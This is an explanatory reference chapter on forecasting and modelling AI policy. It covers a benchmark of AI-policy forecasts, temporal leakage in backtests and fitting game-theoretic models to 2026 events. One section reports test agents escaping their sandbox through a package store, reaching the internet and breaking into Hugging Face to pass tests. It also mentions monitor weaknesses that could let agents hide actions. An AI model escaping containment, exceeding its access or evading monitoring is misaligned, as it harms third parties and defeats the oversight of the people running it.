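Yuan and colleagues compared their simulated firms with written rules, but had no record of real firms' choices. Public policy is better documented, since legislatures publish votes, companies disclose lobbying and regulators announce penalties. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used such records to score language models' forecasts of AI policy. In some tests a single model made the whole forecast, and in others simulated actors each made part of it, so the benchmark also shows whether simulating the actors makes the forecasts more accurate.

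### What the benchmark asks

The collection holds 1,233 bills, laws, regulations and other official measures, many of them from the US. Human annotators labelled 679 policy cases, using cited evidence to record whom the policy affected, what those groups did, and whether they gained or lost. Le and colleagues call these labels Gold. A language model labelled another 4,235 records from retrieved documents, and these Silver labels serve mainly as training data.

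Measures from before 2024 are available for training, and those from 2024 onwards are for testing. The forecaster usually sees a measure's name and a summary, from which a program has removed words such as "vetoed". It then answers three questions:

- **Passage:** will the measure be adopted or fail?
- **Relevance:** which of 34 roles, such as regulators, startups or consumers, will it materially affect?
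- **Impact:** will it help or harm each affected role?

The impact test gives the forecaster the roles that the measure affected. A simulation that had to identify those roles would probably make more mistakes.

### Predicting which measures pass

Le and colleagues score predictions of whether measures pass by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on adopted measures and the accuracy on failed ones, because far more measures fail than pass. Of the 558 AI-related bills they found in the US Congress, only 14 became law, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 97% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

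| What the forecast uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and earlier events | 0.89 |
| The bill and a discussion among simulated actors | 0.96 (contaminated) |

Knowing only where a measure comes from gives a better forecast than reading about the measure itself, probably because of which measures the collection contains. *gps bench ai bills*, the notes to an earlier version with 984 measures, counts 240 that had failed or were no longer live. Of these, 228 came from the US and none from China. Guessing that US bills fail and foreign measures pass would therefore often be right, but it wouldn't help a lobbyist work out which US bills are likely to pass.

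The forecast scores three points above the jurisdiction baseline when it also includes earlier events, such as an incident that prompted the bill. Even this gain is uncertain, because an appendix lists earlier events among the inputs to a forecast that scored only 0.80.

A stricter test used 329 US measures and gave the models only the title, because the summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. The drop reflects more than leakage, since a title contains less information than a summary and testing on one country removes most of what the models could infer from jurisdiction. Still, these scores are little better than always predicting failure.

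### One forecast or many agents

To forecast impact, Le and colleagues gave the same evidence to language models arranged in four ways. In the first, a joint forecast covers every affected role in one reply. In the second, independent agents each answer for one role without seeing the others' answers. In the third, the agents see one another's answers and revise their own once. In the fourth, they spend three rounds choosing whom to persuade, sending messages and updating their answers.

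The score is macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to helping and harming.

| Forecast of impact | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 0.39 |
| Joint forecast | 0.77 |
| Independent agents | 0.65 |
| Agents with one revision | 0.64 |
| Agents after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

Le and colleagues' explanation is that a measure's effect on one group often depends on its effect on others. For example, a rule that restricts online platforms may benefit consumers and regulators. A model that considers all three groups together can use this relationship, while an agent representing only consumers may miss it.

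When asked whether a bill affected them, the agents also answered yes far too often. GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 on relevance with a joint forecast and 0.25 with independent agents. A typical bill affects about 14% of the roles, so a forecaster that listed all 34 roles as affected every time would also score about 0.25.

Three rounds of messages seem to recover some of the lost accuracy on impact, but the gain may not be reliable. In a separate test on 20 measures, independent agents scored 0.735, and none of the three communication styles tested scored higher. Trying to win allies lowered the score to 0.65.

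Giving agents detailed characters also had unreliable effects. Telling each agent its role's goals and fears raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.61 to 0.45. When Le and colleagues added examples of how earlier measures had affected such actors, both models scored above 0.7.

The simulation did show which agents tried to influence which others. In 77% of cases, the agent they approached already shared their position, so they were mostly gathering allies rather than trying to convert opponents. An analyst might find this useful, but the impact scores can't show whether real lobbying followed the same pattern.

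An appendix tests how well language models predict what each actor did in response to a measure, which is the part of the feedback loop that matters most for models of regulation. The models chose from 15 kinds of action, including complying, lobbying and suing. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.15 and the larger Qwen model 0.13, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". Giving the models the actor's past behaviour raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 0.18 and Qwen's to 0.25. The models were much better at judging whether a rule would hurt a company than at predicting what the company would do about it.

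### Which fine-tuned scores can be compared

Le and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it further on labelled cases. They conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest forecasts of impact. The scores come from two sets of test cases, both different from the set that produced the 0.77 for the joint forecast.

| Test set | Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs of measure and actor | Small model, untrained | 0.604 |
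| Human-labelled pairs | Small model, trained on Silver | 0.630 |
| Human-labelled pairs | Small model, trained on Gold | 0.673 |
| Human-labelled pairs | Small model, trained on both | 0.716 |
| 1,331 pairs with Gold and Silver labels | DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 0.56 |
| 1,331 pairs with Gold and Silver labels | Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 0.67 |
| 1,331 pairs with Gold and Silver labels | Small model, trained on both | 0.85 |

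The first four rows are comparable with one another, and so are the last three. The first group shows that training helps the small model and that adding Silver labels to Gold ones helps further. It doesn't show whether the trained model would beat a joint forecast, because it includes no joint forecast on the same pairs.

In the second group, the fine-tuned model clearly beats much larger models that weren't fine-tuned. But a language model produced some of the labels in both the training and test sets, so the fine-tuned model may partly have learned to imitate that model's labelling. The fine-tuned model's relevance score of 0.62 also isn't comparable with the earlier 0.39, because it uses 12 broad roles instead of 34.

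### A partly correct simulation

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a US federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power. In a simulation of the pilot, the agent playing Nvidia proposed working with Microsoft to supply computing infrastructure. The agent playing Microsoft, which hadn't seen this proposal, suggested a similar arrangement with Nvidia.

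In the real pilot, Nvidia committed $30 million, mostly in cloud computing, and Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits. They were among six companies that made separate commitments to one government programme, rather than partners in a deal with each other. The simulation correctly predicted two of the contributors and what they would offer, but not the government's role in bringing them together. Someone who relied on it to design a similar programme might wait for companies to pair up instead of having the government invite them.

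Le and colleagues chose their example, Nvidia and Microsoft, from seven pairs of agents that proposed working with each other. It shows what a partial success looks like, but not how often the simulation produces one.

The other main example is the October 2022 US export controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Acting alone, the agent for the US executive called for extending the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. After an agent for the chipmakers offered it data and help with lobbying allies, it settled for adjusted limits. In another run, ten agents exchanged 270 messages about the controls and none changed its position. How well lobbying works in this simulation therefore seems to depend on how the program lets the agents negotiate.

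The executive agent's first proposal also seems to draw on knowledge of later events. Le and colleagues limit each agent's evidence to what was available before the decision, but Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 controls.

### How the outcome leaks into the forecast

The agent's early knowledge of these chips looks like temporal leakage. A language model asked to forecast the fate of a 2024 bill as if it were still 2024 may likewise have read about the governor's veto during training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that any later text reflecting the outcome can help a model, even if the model never saw the test question.

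Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no such memory would give a bill a 40% chance of passing, and the bill passes. The Brier score squares the error, so the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

For this reason, Le and colleagues treat the score of 0.96 for passage as an upper bound, not a result. It is seven points higher than the best forecast without agents. The agents' discussion may have improved the forecast, but the same improvement could occur if agents remembered the outcome and mentioned it to one another.

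Le and colleagues tested three models' knowledge of six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. GPT-3.5, their main forecaster, got four right even though its training data supposedly ended in September 2021. OpenAI released that version in June 2023, so its training data can't include outcomes from 2024, and some of its answers may have been guesses. Its impact scores are therefore less likely than those of newer models to reflect memorized outcomes, although a summary written after the event could still reveal the outcome.

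Official cutoff dates can also be too late. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training text of an open model, OLMo-2, for documents from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. The latest were from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably judge when a piece of their knowledge became available. Checking whether a model does worse on events after its cutoff isn't enough either, because accuracy can also fall without leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge goes stale. When Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions whose answers emerged after their cutoffs, four still did significantly better on the earlier questions.

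Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from leakage. They suggest looking for a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the events in the test. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five leading models that had looked suspicious. Tests on past events can still be useful, but they need an outside reference, such as a known cutoff or an earlier model.

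### A simulated company replays fifty years

The problem is harder to control when a simulation runs through decades of history. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), language models run a company that must reinvent itself in nine eras from 1990 to 2040. In each era, departments write proposals from a dated briefing, a "Red Team" attacks them, and the board decides what to build. A judge then scores the decision and records lessons for the next era. The judge can compare the first six eras with real history.

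The company's scores rose over those six eras in all four runs. But each total includes a rating for avoiding hindsight, and that rating tended to be lower when the total was higher, with a correlation of −0.58 after allowing for differences between runs. The scores may have risen because the company learned from its record of past lessons, or because the language model had more information about recent technology. Ghosh concludes that historical eras can't separate the two explanations.

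Leakage can also enter through the choice of facts. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a proposal for linked documents at CERN, the physics laboratory where the Web began. The proposal was public by then, but few people in 1990 would have known to single it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem with web searches restricted by date. One search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

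In all 24 historical decisions, the judge rated the company better at spotting the next technology than at choosing what to build. In one run, a department identified linked documents in 1990, but the board chose to build an email gateway. Ghosh connects this gap with research showing that real companies stay close to what they already do well. The rules against hindsight might also explain it, if the departments drew on knowledge of what happened later and the board avoided acting on that knowledge too obviously.

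The Red Team is the closest thing this company has to a safety team. In one run, it demanded numerical targets before any product went ahead, and the board always agreed. The company ran small trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product, yet it had the highest average score over the historical eras. The scoring rewarded discipline and gave no separate penalty for missed opportunities. A simulation of an AI company could similarly make the safety team look successful if its scoring counted the harm the team prevents but not the useful work the team stops.

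This result comes from one run, in which the same language model played the company and its judge. In the later runs, the model had probably also seen records from the first. Ghosh proposes using a judge from a different model family and testing on periods after the model's training ended, as well as on an invented history that no model could have learned in training.

### Eleven failures and their official inquiries

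An appendix to *GPS-BENCH* compares a language model's diagnoses with official inquiries into 11 failures, including Fukushima, the Boeing 737 MAX and the British Post Office's Horizon software. For each case, the model received neutral facts without the inquiry's conclusion and had to name the safeguard that failed, such as enforcement or independent verification. It agreed with the inquiry in 8 of the 11 cases, while always answering "verification" would have been right in 4.

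Le and colleagues had labelled eight of these failures themselves, and their labels matched the inquiries in only four. The model matched the inquiries in five of the same eight, just one more. The three it did not match were all verification failures in which officials trusted an automated system that nobody had independently checked.

The model may also have memorised the answers, since these failures are famous and leaving an inquiry's conclusion out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the training data. Another difficulty, shown by the paper's own score, is that a failure can have several reasonable diagnoses. For the 2003 North American blackout, the inquiry emphasised reliability standards that nobody could enforce, while Le and colleagues had recorded a lack of backup capacity.

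Agents also played an AI developer, a regulator and a third party in seven scenarios, without being told which safeguard was weak. The safeguard that failed matched the authors' label in four scenarios, or five when a different model interpreted the transcripts. Those labels matched only half of the inquiries, so this is weak evidence that the agents found the real point of failure.

### Predictions that nobody can remember

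A forecast made before an outcome occurs can't be influenced by knowledge of it. Le and colleagues have kept 68 dated predictions about pending measures, which they plan to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

They have to wait because success and failure become visible at different times. A bill passes on a known date, but a bill that fails may remain in committee until the legislature adjourns. They found 19 measures introduced after January 2025 that had both an outcome and usable evidence, and 18 of those had passed. Whoever scores the predictions will also need to check what "active" means, because 220 federal bills in the earlier version of the dataset still had that status after their Congress had ended.

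The test may be too small to show much about how well passage can be predicted. If these 68 measures pass at the same rate as the 558 congressional bills, we would expect fewer than two to become law. If exactly two passed, predicting one of them correctly rather than incorrectly would raise balanced accuracy by 0.25. At the same rate, there is also about an 18% chance that none would pass, in which case balanced accuracy couldn't be calculated. Scoring the predicted probabilities would use more of the information, but Le and colleagues would also need to score a simple forecast that gives every bill the same small chance, for comparison.

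For simulations of companies and regulators, a more useful registered forecast would state what each company will do if a particular rule passes, and could include a deadline. Le and colleagues' simulator already produces dated predictions of this type. Such forecasts would test the simulated responses directly, but only for rules that legislatures adopt.

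## Calibrating the models against events at AI companies

Le and colleagues can't score their forecasts until Congress adjourns. Modellers who want an answer sooner can calibrate a model against past events by choosing parameter values that make its output match the record. A good match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any record.

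### Fitting a model to a history

Before running the model, the modeller decides what counts as an incident, a pause or an investigation, writes down how to date each one, and codes the whole record by those rules. Someone who codes the events after seeing the first runs will be tempted to shift dates or leave out events that don't fit the model. It helps if two people code the record separately, since their disagreements show which rules are vague.

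The modeller then picks several patterns that the model must reproduce with a single set of parameter values. For an AI company, these could be how long it takes to respond to an incident, how long its pauses last and whether its rivals pause too. The modeller searches wide ranges of values and keeps every set that reproduces all the patterns, not only the best-fitting one. Finally, the modeller tests these sets on episodes not used in the fitting. Even this test is imperfect for past events, because the modeller usually knows how they ended.

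Economists did something similar for the computer industry. In *'History-friendly' models of industry evolution*, Malerba, Orsenigo and Winter (1999) turned historians' verbal explanation of the industry into equations. They found that the equations were consistent and could generate the facts they were supposed to explain.

*History-Friendly models* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) lists the facts that one version of the model had to reproduce together. IBM came to dominate the mainframe market and kept its lead when microprocessors arrived. It then won a substantial share of the personal computer market but never dominated it. In the model, firms start with random budgets, spend them on research and begin selling once a design is good enough. Mainframe buyers tend to stay with the market leader, while personal computer buyers care more about price and quality. With these settings,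 the model reproduces the industry's history.

The simulated history depends on the model's settings. When Malerba and colleagues made mainframe buyers less loyal, the market became much less concentrated. When they introduced microprocessors earlier, before any firm dominated, the simulated IBM did not win a significant share of the personal computer market.

The modellers set loyalty high because historians had already named it as a cause of IBM's success, and they copied IBM's method of entering the new market, which was to found a separate division. The match shows that the historians' explanation is sufficient to produce the history, but not that it is right.

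Malerba and colleagues also worried that very different earlier models in their field had all reproduced the same general facts, perhaps because the facts were too loosely specified to rule anything out. They responded by requiring a model to explain more facts jointly, including the order in which things happened. Ecologists do something similar, which they call pattern-oriented modelling. A forest model may produce the right number of trees for the wrong reasons, but fewer wrong models will also produce the right mix of ages and the right gaps in the canopy.

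### Two companies with the same record

Equifinality means that different models or parameter values fit the same record equally well. Suppose that safety staff at a company notice 100 serious problems in a year and that 12 of them delay a release. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Problems that staff report | Reports that managers act on | Delays | Delays if staff reported 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
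| Staff afraid to report | 20% | 60% | 12 | 48 |
| Managers reluctant to listen | 60% | 20% | 12 | 16 |

A modeller who knows only the number of delays can't tell these two companies apart. But a whistleblower protection law that raised reporting to 80% would quadruple the delays at the first company and increase them by only a third at the second. The number of reports on file distinguishes the companies, since the first has 20 and the second has 60. Outsiders rarely see such files, so modellers of real AI companies often lack the data that would help most.

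The two episodes below illustrate the method. They do not test a fitted model, because a handful of pauses at a few companies is far too little data to estimate the parameters of any model in this reference.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used an internal store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, largely in search of ways to pass the tests. A research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release did most of this.

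The first message on the board dates from 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who responded when the package store failed in early July didn't know about the board. They rebuilt the store, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back online, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

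Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and two days later the company said publicly that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

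OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That document also rates Astra, the company's next flagship, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

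Astra had nothing to do with the break-in, but early evidence of its abilities was one of the two reasons the company gave for slowing down. A modeller who coded the August pause only as a response to the break-in would overstate the incident's effect.

On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI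 представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### How long each response took

The length of a delay depends on the event from which the modeller measures it. The table uses three possible starting points: the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, the break-in on 11 July and OpenAI's public admission on 21 July. The day counts are this reference's own calculations.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Days from first internet access | Days from break-in | Days from admission |
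|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 19 July | 54 | 8 | 2 days before |
| Members of Congress introduce a bill | 23 July | 58 | 12 | 2 |
| State attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | By 4 August | 70 | 24 | 14 |
| Alabama announces a subpoena | 24 August | 90 | 44 | 34 |
| California sues | 16 November | 174 | 128 | 118 |
| Congress passes a binding law | Not by 4 December | More than 192 | More than 146 | More than 136 |

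Fifteen state attorneys general sent the August letter, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the subpoena. Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

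Even the last row depends on a judgement about what counts as a binding rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes government approval before a release as the administration's current approach, although no statute requires it. A modeller who counted this informal approval as a binding rule would record a much shorter delay.

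OpenAI's response seems to have sped up between the two incidents. According to California's complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company detected the September escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours. A model with one fixed delay for the company could not represent this change.

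The complaint also shows how incomplete the public record may be. California says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. These allegations are untested, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the figures are right, a modeller who relied on public reports would have set the incident rate at about a third of its true value, and probably compensated by making the simulated public or regulator too sensitive to each incident.

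### The race model and OpenAI's pauses

In Han and colleagues' race model, companies in a short race come to skip safety work unless a setback is very likely, and no strategy has a company stop because of its own accident. We would therefore expect OpenAI to have carried on, but it paused twice and held back a release. Each time, it resumed training within about two weeks, except for its largest run and some smaller experiments. A supporter of the race model could argue that competition kept the pauses short.

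Calibration should determine how large that competitive pressure was, and the speed advantage seems the easiest parameter to estimate. OpenAI's two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. A rival that skipped both would have trained for 73 days to OpenAI's 48, making it 1.52 times as fast, which is close to the 1.5 that Han and colleagues assumed.

The agreement disappears if the modeller measures over a year, because 25 days out of 365 make the rival only 1.07 times as fast. In the model, regulation is harmful if the setback risk is below 0.34 with the first estimate, or below 0.07 with the second. A setback risk of 0.2 would therefore count against regulation with the first estimate and in favour of it with the second. Both estimates probably overstate the advantage of skipping the pauses, because much of OpenAI's other work continued during them.

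There is at least one published figure for the cost of safety. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This figure can't go straight into the model, because the model subtracts the cost of safety from income, and nobody outside the company knows how much income a day of monitored training produces. There is no comparable figure for the setback risk.

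The need for repairs is a simpler explanation that fits the pauses equally well. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a company in that position would stop to repair its systems even if it had no rivals. Pauses for repairs should be longer when the fault is more serious, whereas competition should make pauses shorter when a rival is close behind. Two pauses at one company aren't enough to separate these effects.

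Holding back the September episode would make a slightly better test. A modeller who had seen only the summer's events could have predicted September with the crude rule that OpenAI pauses for two weeks after its agents escape, and would have been wrong by three days. A race model fitted to the same events would have to beat this rule to justify its extra parameters. It would also have to account for the shelved release, which the rule ignores.

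### The regulator models and the attorneys general

In Alalawi and colleagues' game, regulators enforce the rules more when violations are common if they earn a reward for each company they catch. The quick response of the attorneys general resembles this pattern, since voters elect most of them and a case against a famous company brings publicity. The announcements that accompanied the August letter included the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

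The break-in became public only in July, so an official with no interest in publicity might have acted at the same time. Comparing attorneys general who faced an election in November with those who didn't could separate the two explanations. If rewards matter, those facing an election should have joined sooner or pursued the case harder, after adjusting for party and office size.

The size of the fine is another parameter that the record seems to supply. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is probably far less than a two-week pause costs OpenAI. A fine that small would hardly deter anyone, so the regulator models would predict little change in behaviour.

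But a court could count violations differently. California also wants an order that would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In the model, a regulator can only fine a developer. The order would matter more than a fine, and it would make the careful option compulsory.

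The first federal bill would not have applied to an incident like this one. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch. A modeller who took the fine from the bill's text would therefore greatly overstate the penalty for the event that prompted the bill.

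### The stock-and-flow model and the missing law

Petillo and colleagues' chain from harm to regulation includes losses and delays, so we would expect a slow and weakened response, and events mostly fit that expectation. Fifty-one days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and Hugging Face's disclosure, which means that much of the delay came before the public could react. On 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee.

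In the small reconstruction of their model, no limiter can hold capability steady if its delay exceeds about 1.44 times the time capability would take to double without a limit. The delay counted from the break-in is 146 days, which is already too long if capability doubles in less than 101 days. The delay counted from the first internet access is too long if capability doubles in less than 133 days. The true delay will be longer than either count, because Congress hadn't legislated by 4 December and a law might then take months to have any effect.

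One part of the record fits less well with the argument by Petillo and colleagues that voluntary commitments reduce the pressure for regulation. In September, the chief executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The proposals before Congress then became stronger. By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, there were three serious bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

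The accord may still have delayed a law. A fitted model could reproduce the stronger bills by raising the public's sensitivity to incidents, but the November elections also explain them. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI and data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about a data centre near their home.

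AP also links the urgency in Congress that week to hearings about Nvidia's chief executive and the risk of advanced chips reaching China. A model that included only incidents at AI companies would attribute the effects of the hearings and the chip risk to the break-in.

### Restraint that depends on a lead

In the second episode, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Semafor reported at the time of the change, in February 2026, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

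In Han and colleagues' model, Conditionally Safe companies respond to a rival's last move, whereas a company that pauses only when it is well ahead responds to its position in the race.

Suppose every company adopted the same rule and defined a significant lead as three months. Only the leader could ever pause. If it was four months ahead, it could pause for one month before its lead fell to three months. In a closer race, with a lead of two months, no company would pause, even though every company had sincerely promised to do so under the right conditions.

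OpenAI's pause in August fits this account poorly. OpenAI announced it days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

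If Anthropic's pause began after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic may have been copying OpenAI. If it began earlier, OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, or neither company may have known what the other was doing. A modeler who coded the pauses by announcement date would be assuming an order of moves without evidence.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies and for coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety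 and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

| Model | What it would lead us to expect | What happened | Explanation that fits equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Companies in a close race don't slow down alone | OpenAI matched a pledge on evaluators, and Meta delayed a model while seeing no need for a general slowdown | Each company was dealing with faults in its own models |
| Regulator | Promises lapse if nobody enforces them | The White House set a deadline for hiring auditors | Companies wanted outside approval for commercial reasons |
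| Stock-and-flow | Voluntary commitments weaken the case for a law | Stronger bills followed the pledges | The elections changed what Congress was likely to pass |

OpenAI and Anthropic read the same news, face many of the same officials and, according to Axios, were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have led both companies to accept outside evaluators. The matching pledge therefore may not be a response to a rival, though it resembles the responses that Fernández Domingos and Han found among their volunteers, who were strangers in random pairs.

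A company also gives up much less by matching a promise to admit evaluators than by matching a pause. A modeller who coded both as Safe play would overstate how responsive OpenAI was to its rival. The pledge could still make later pauses more likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies hold back only if each learns quickly that the other has stopped, and an evaluator with access to training records might be able to confirm that a company has stopped.

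An early example suggests that checking a company's claims takes time. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but in late October they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If confirming a pause took as long, a rival might have to decide whether to continue before it knew whether the other company had paused.

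Modelers could also hold back data on the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors and use it to test the models. If companies mainly follow their rivals, most of the hiring should come soon after a leading developer announces its auditor, whenever that happens. If they mainly respond to the government, they should hire just before the deadline, whatever the others do. The models should also predict how much access each auditor gets, because a company could meet the deadline by hiring someone who sees very little.

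## What fieldwork on safety teams shows that the models omit

An auditor with full access to a company's records can still miss a danger that everyone there knows about. Before each of NASA's two fatal shuttle accidents, engineers had repeatedly recorded the fault that caused it and judged the shuttle safe to fly. The fault was erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in Challenger's case and foam breaking off during launch in Columbia's. *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how people whose job was to find such dangers came to accept them.

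### How the shuttle's faults became acceptable

The shuttle was an experimental craft, and parts of it behaved unexpectedly on every flight. Engineers had to sort the dangerous anomalies from the harmless ones using confusing evidence. After a flight with damage, the next might come back with less or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some damage was worse than anyone expected but happened in circumstances so unusual that engineers doubted they would recur. Other damage became so frequent that it looked normal. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the fault was tolerable, and each decision to fly set a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

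She doesn't think managers knowingly broke the rules and risked the crew's lives. People at NASA knew about the faults. Managers grounded the shuttle when they saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. They also followed the agency's procedures, which convinced them that they had done everything possible for safety.

Schedule pressure still matters in her account, because NASA would not stop flying to analyse an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the schedule directly affected how managers handled the foam strike. Self-interest may therefore explain part of what happened, since it is easier to believe a fault is harmless when the alternative is a missed launch.

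The checks failed because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure obscures how serious a problem is even though nobody is hiding it. NASA's four-level review before each launch was open and adversarial, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. The safety staff couldn't run independent tests and heard about a problem only if engineers already considered it serious. An outside panel was more independent but inspected NASA infrequently.

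After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA also set up a new safety office, but without the direct authority that investigators had recommended. Seventeen years later, the same pattern led to the loss of Columbia. This is some evidence, from a single agency, that the structure mattered more than the individuals.

### What a stock or a payoff can represent

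A stock-and-flow model can represent much of this. The simulation of NASA includes safety budgets and staff numbers that rise and fall. A modeller can also include a standard that slips after every safe flight, like the drifting norm in the two-equation model of a company's safety margin.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, but that record proved little about its safety. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A manager who calculated the odds would not have treated the record as proof of safety.

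Changes in what people regard as a problem are harder to represent. A stock of unresolved faults shrinks when engineers fix them or stop calling them faults. In the NASA simulation, people report fewer problems when they are afraid to speak. Removing that fear would have done little about the foam, because even before the first launch NASA had budgeted for damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance.

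Payoffs have a similar limitation. A company in the race model chooses between safe and unsafe play, whereas NASA's managers believed they were already being safe. A larger penalty for unsafe play might have made them check more carefully, but it could not have changed their choice as directly as it does in the model.

The O-ring and foam faults became acceptable in different ways. Engineers wrote worried memos about the O-rings, but there was no similar trail of memos about the foam. A modeller could add a threshold for how much damage counts as an anomaly and let it rise after each safe flight, but a single threshold that rose at a steady rate would not represent this difference.

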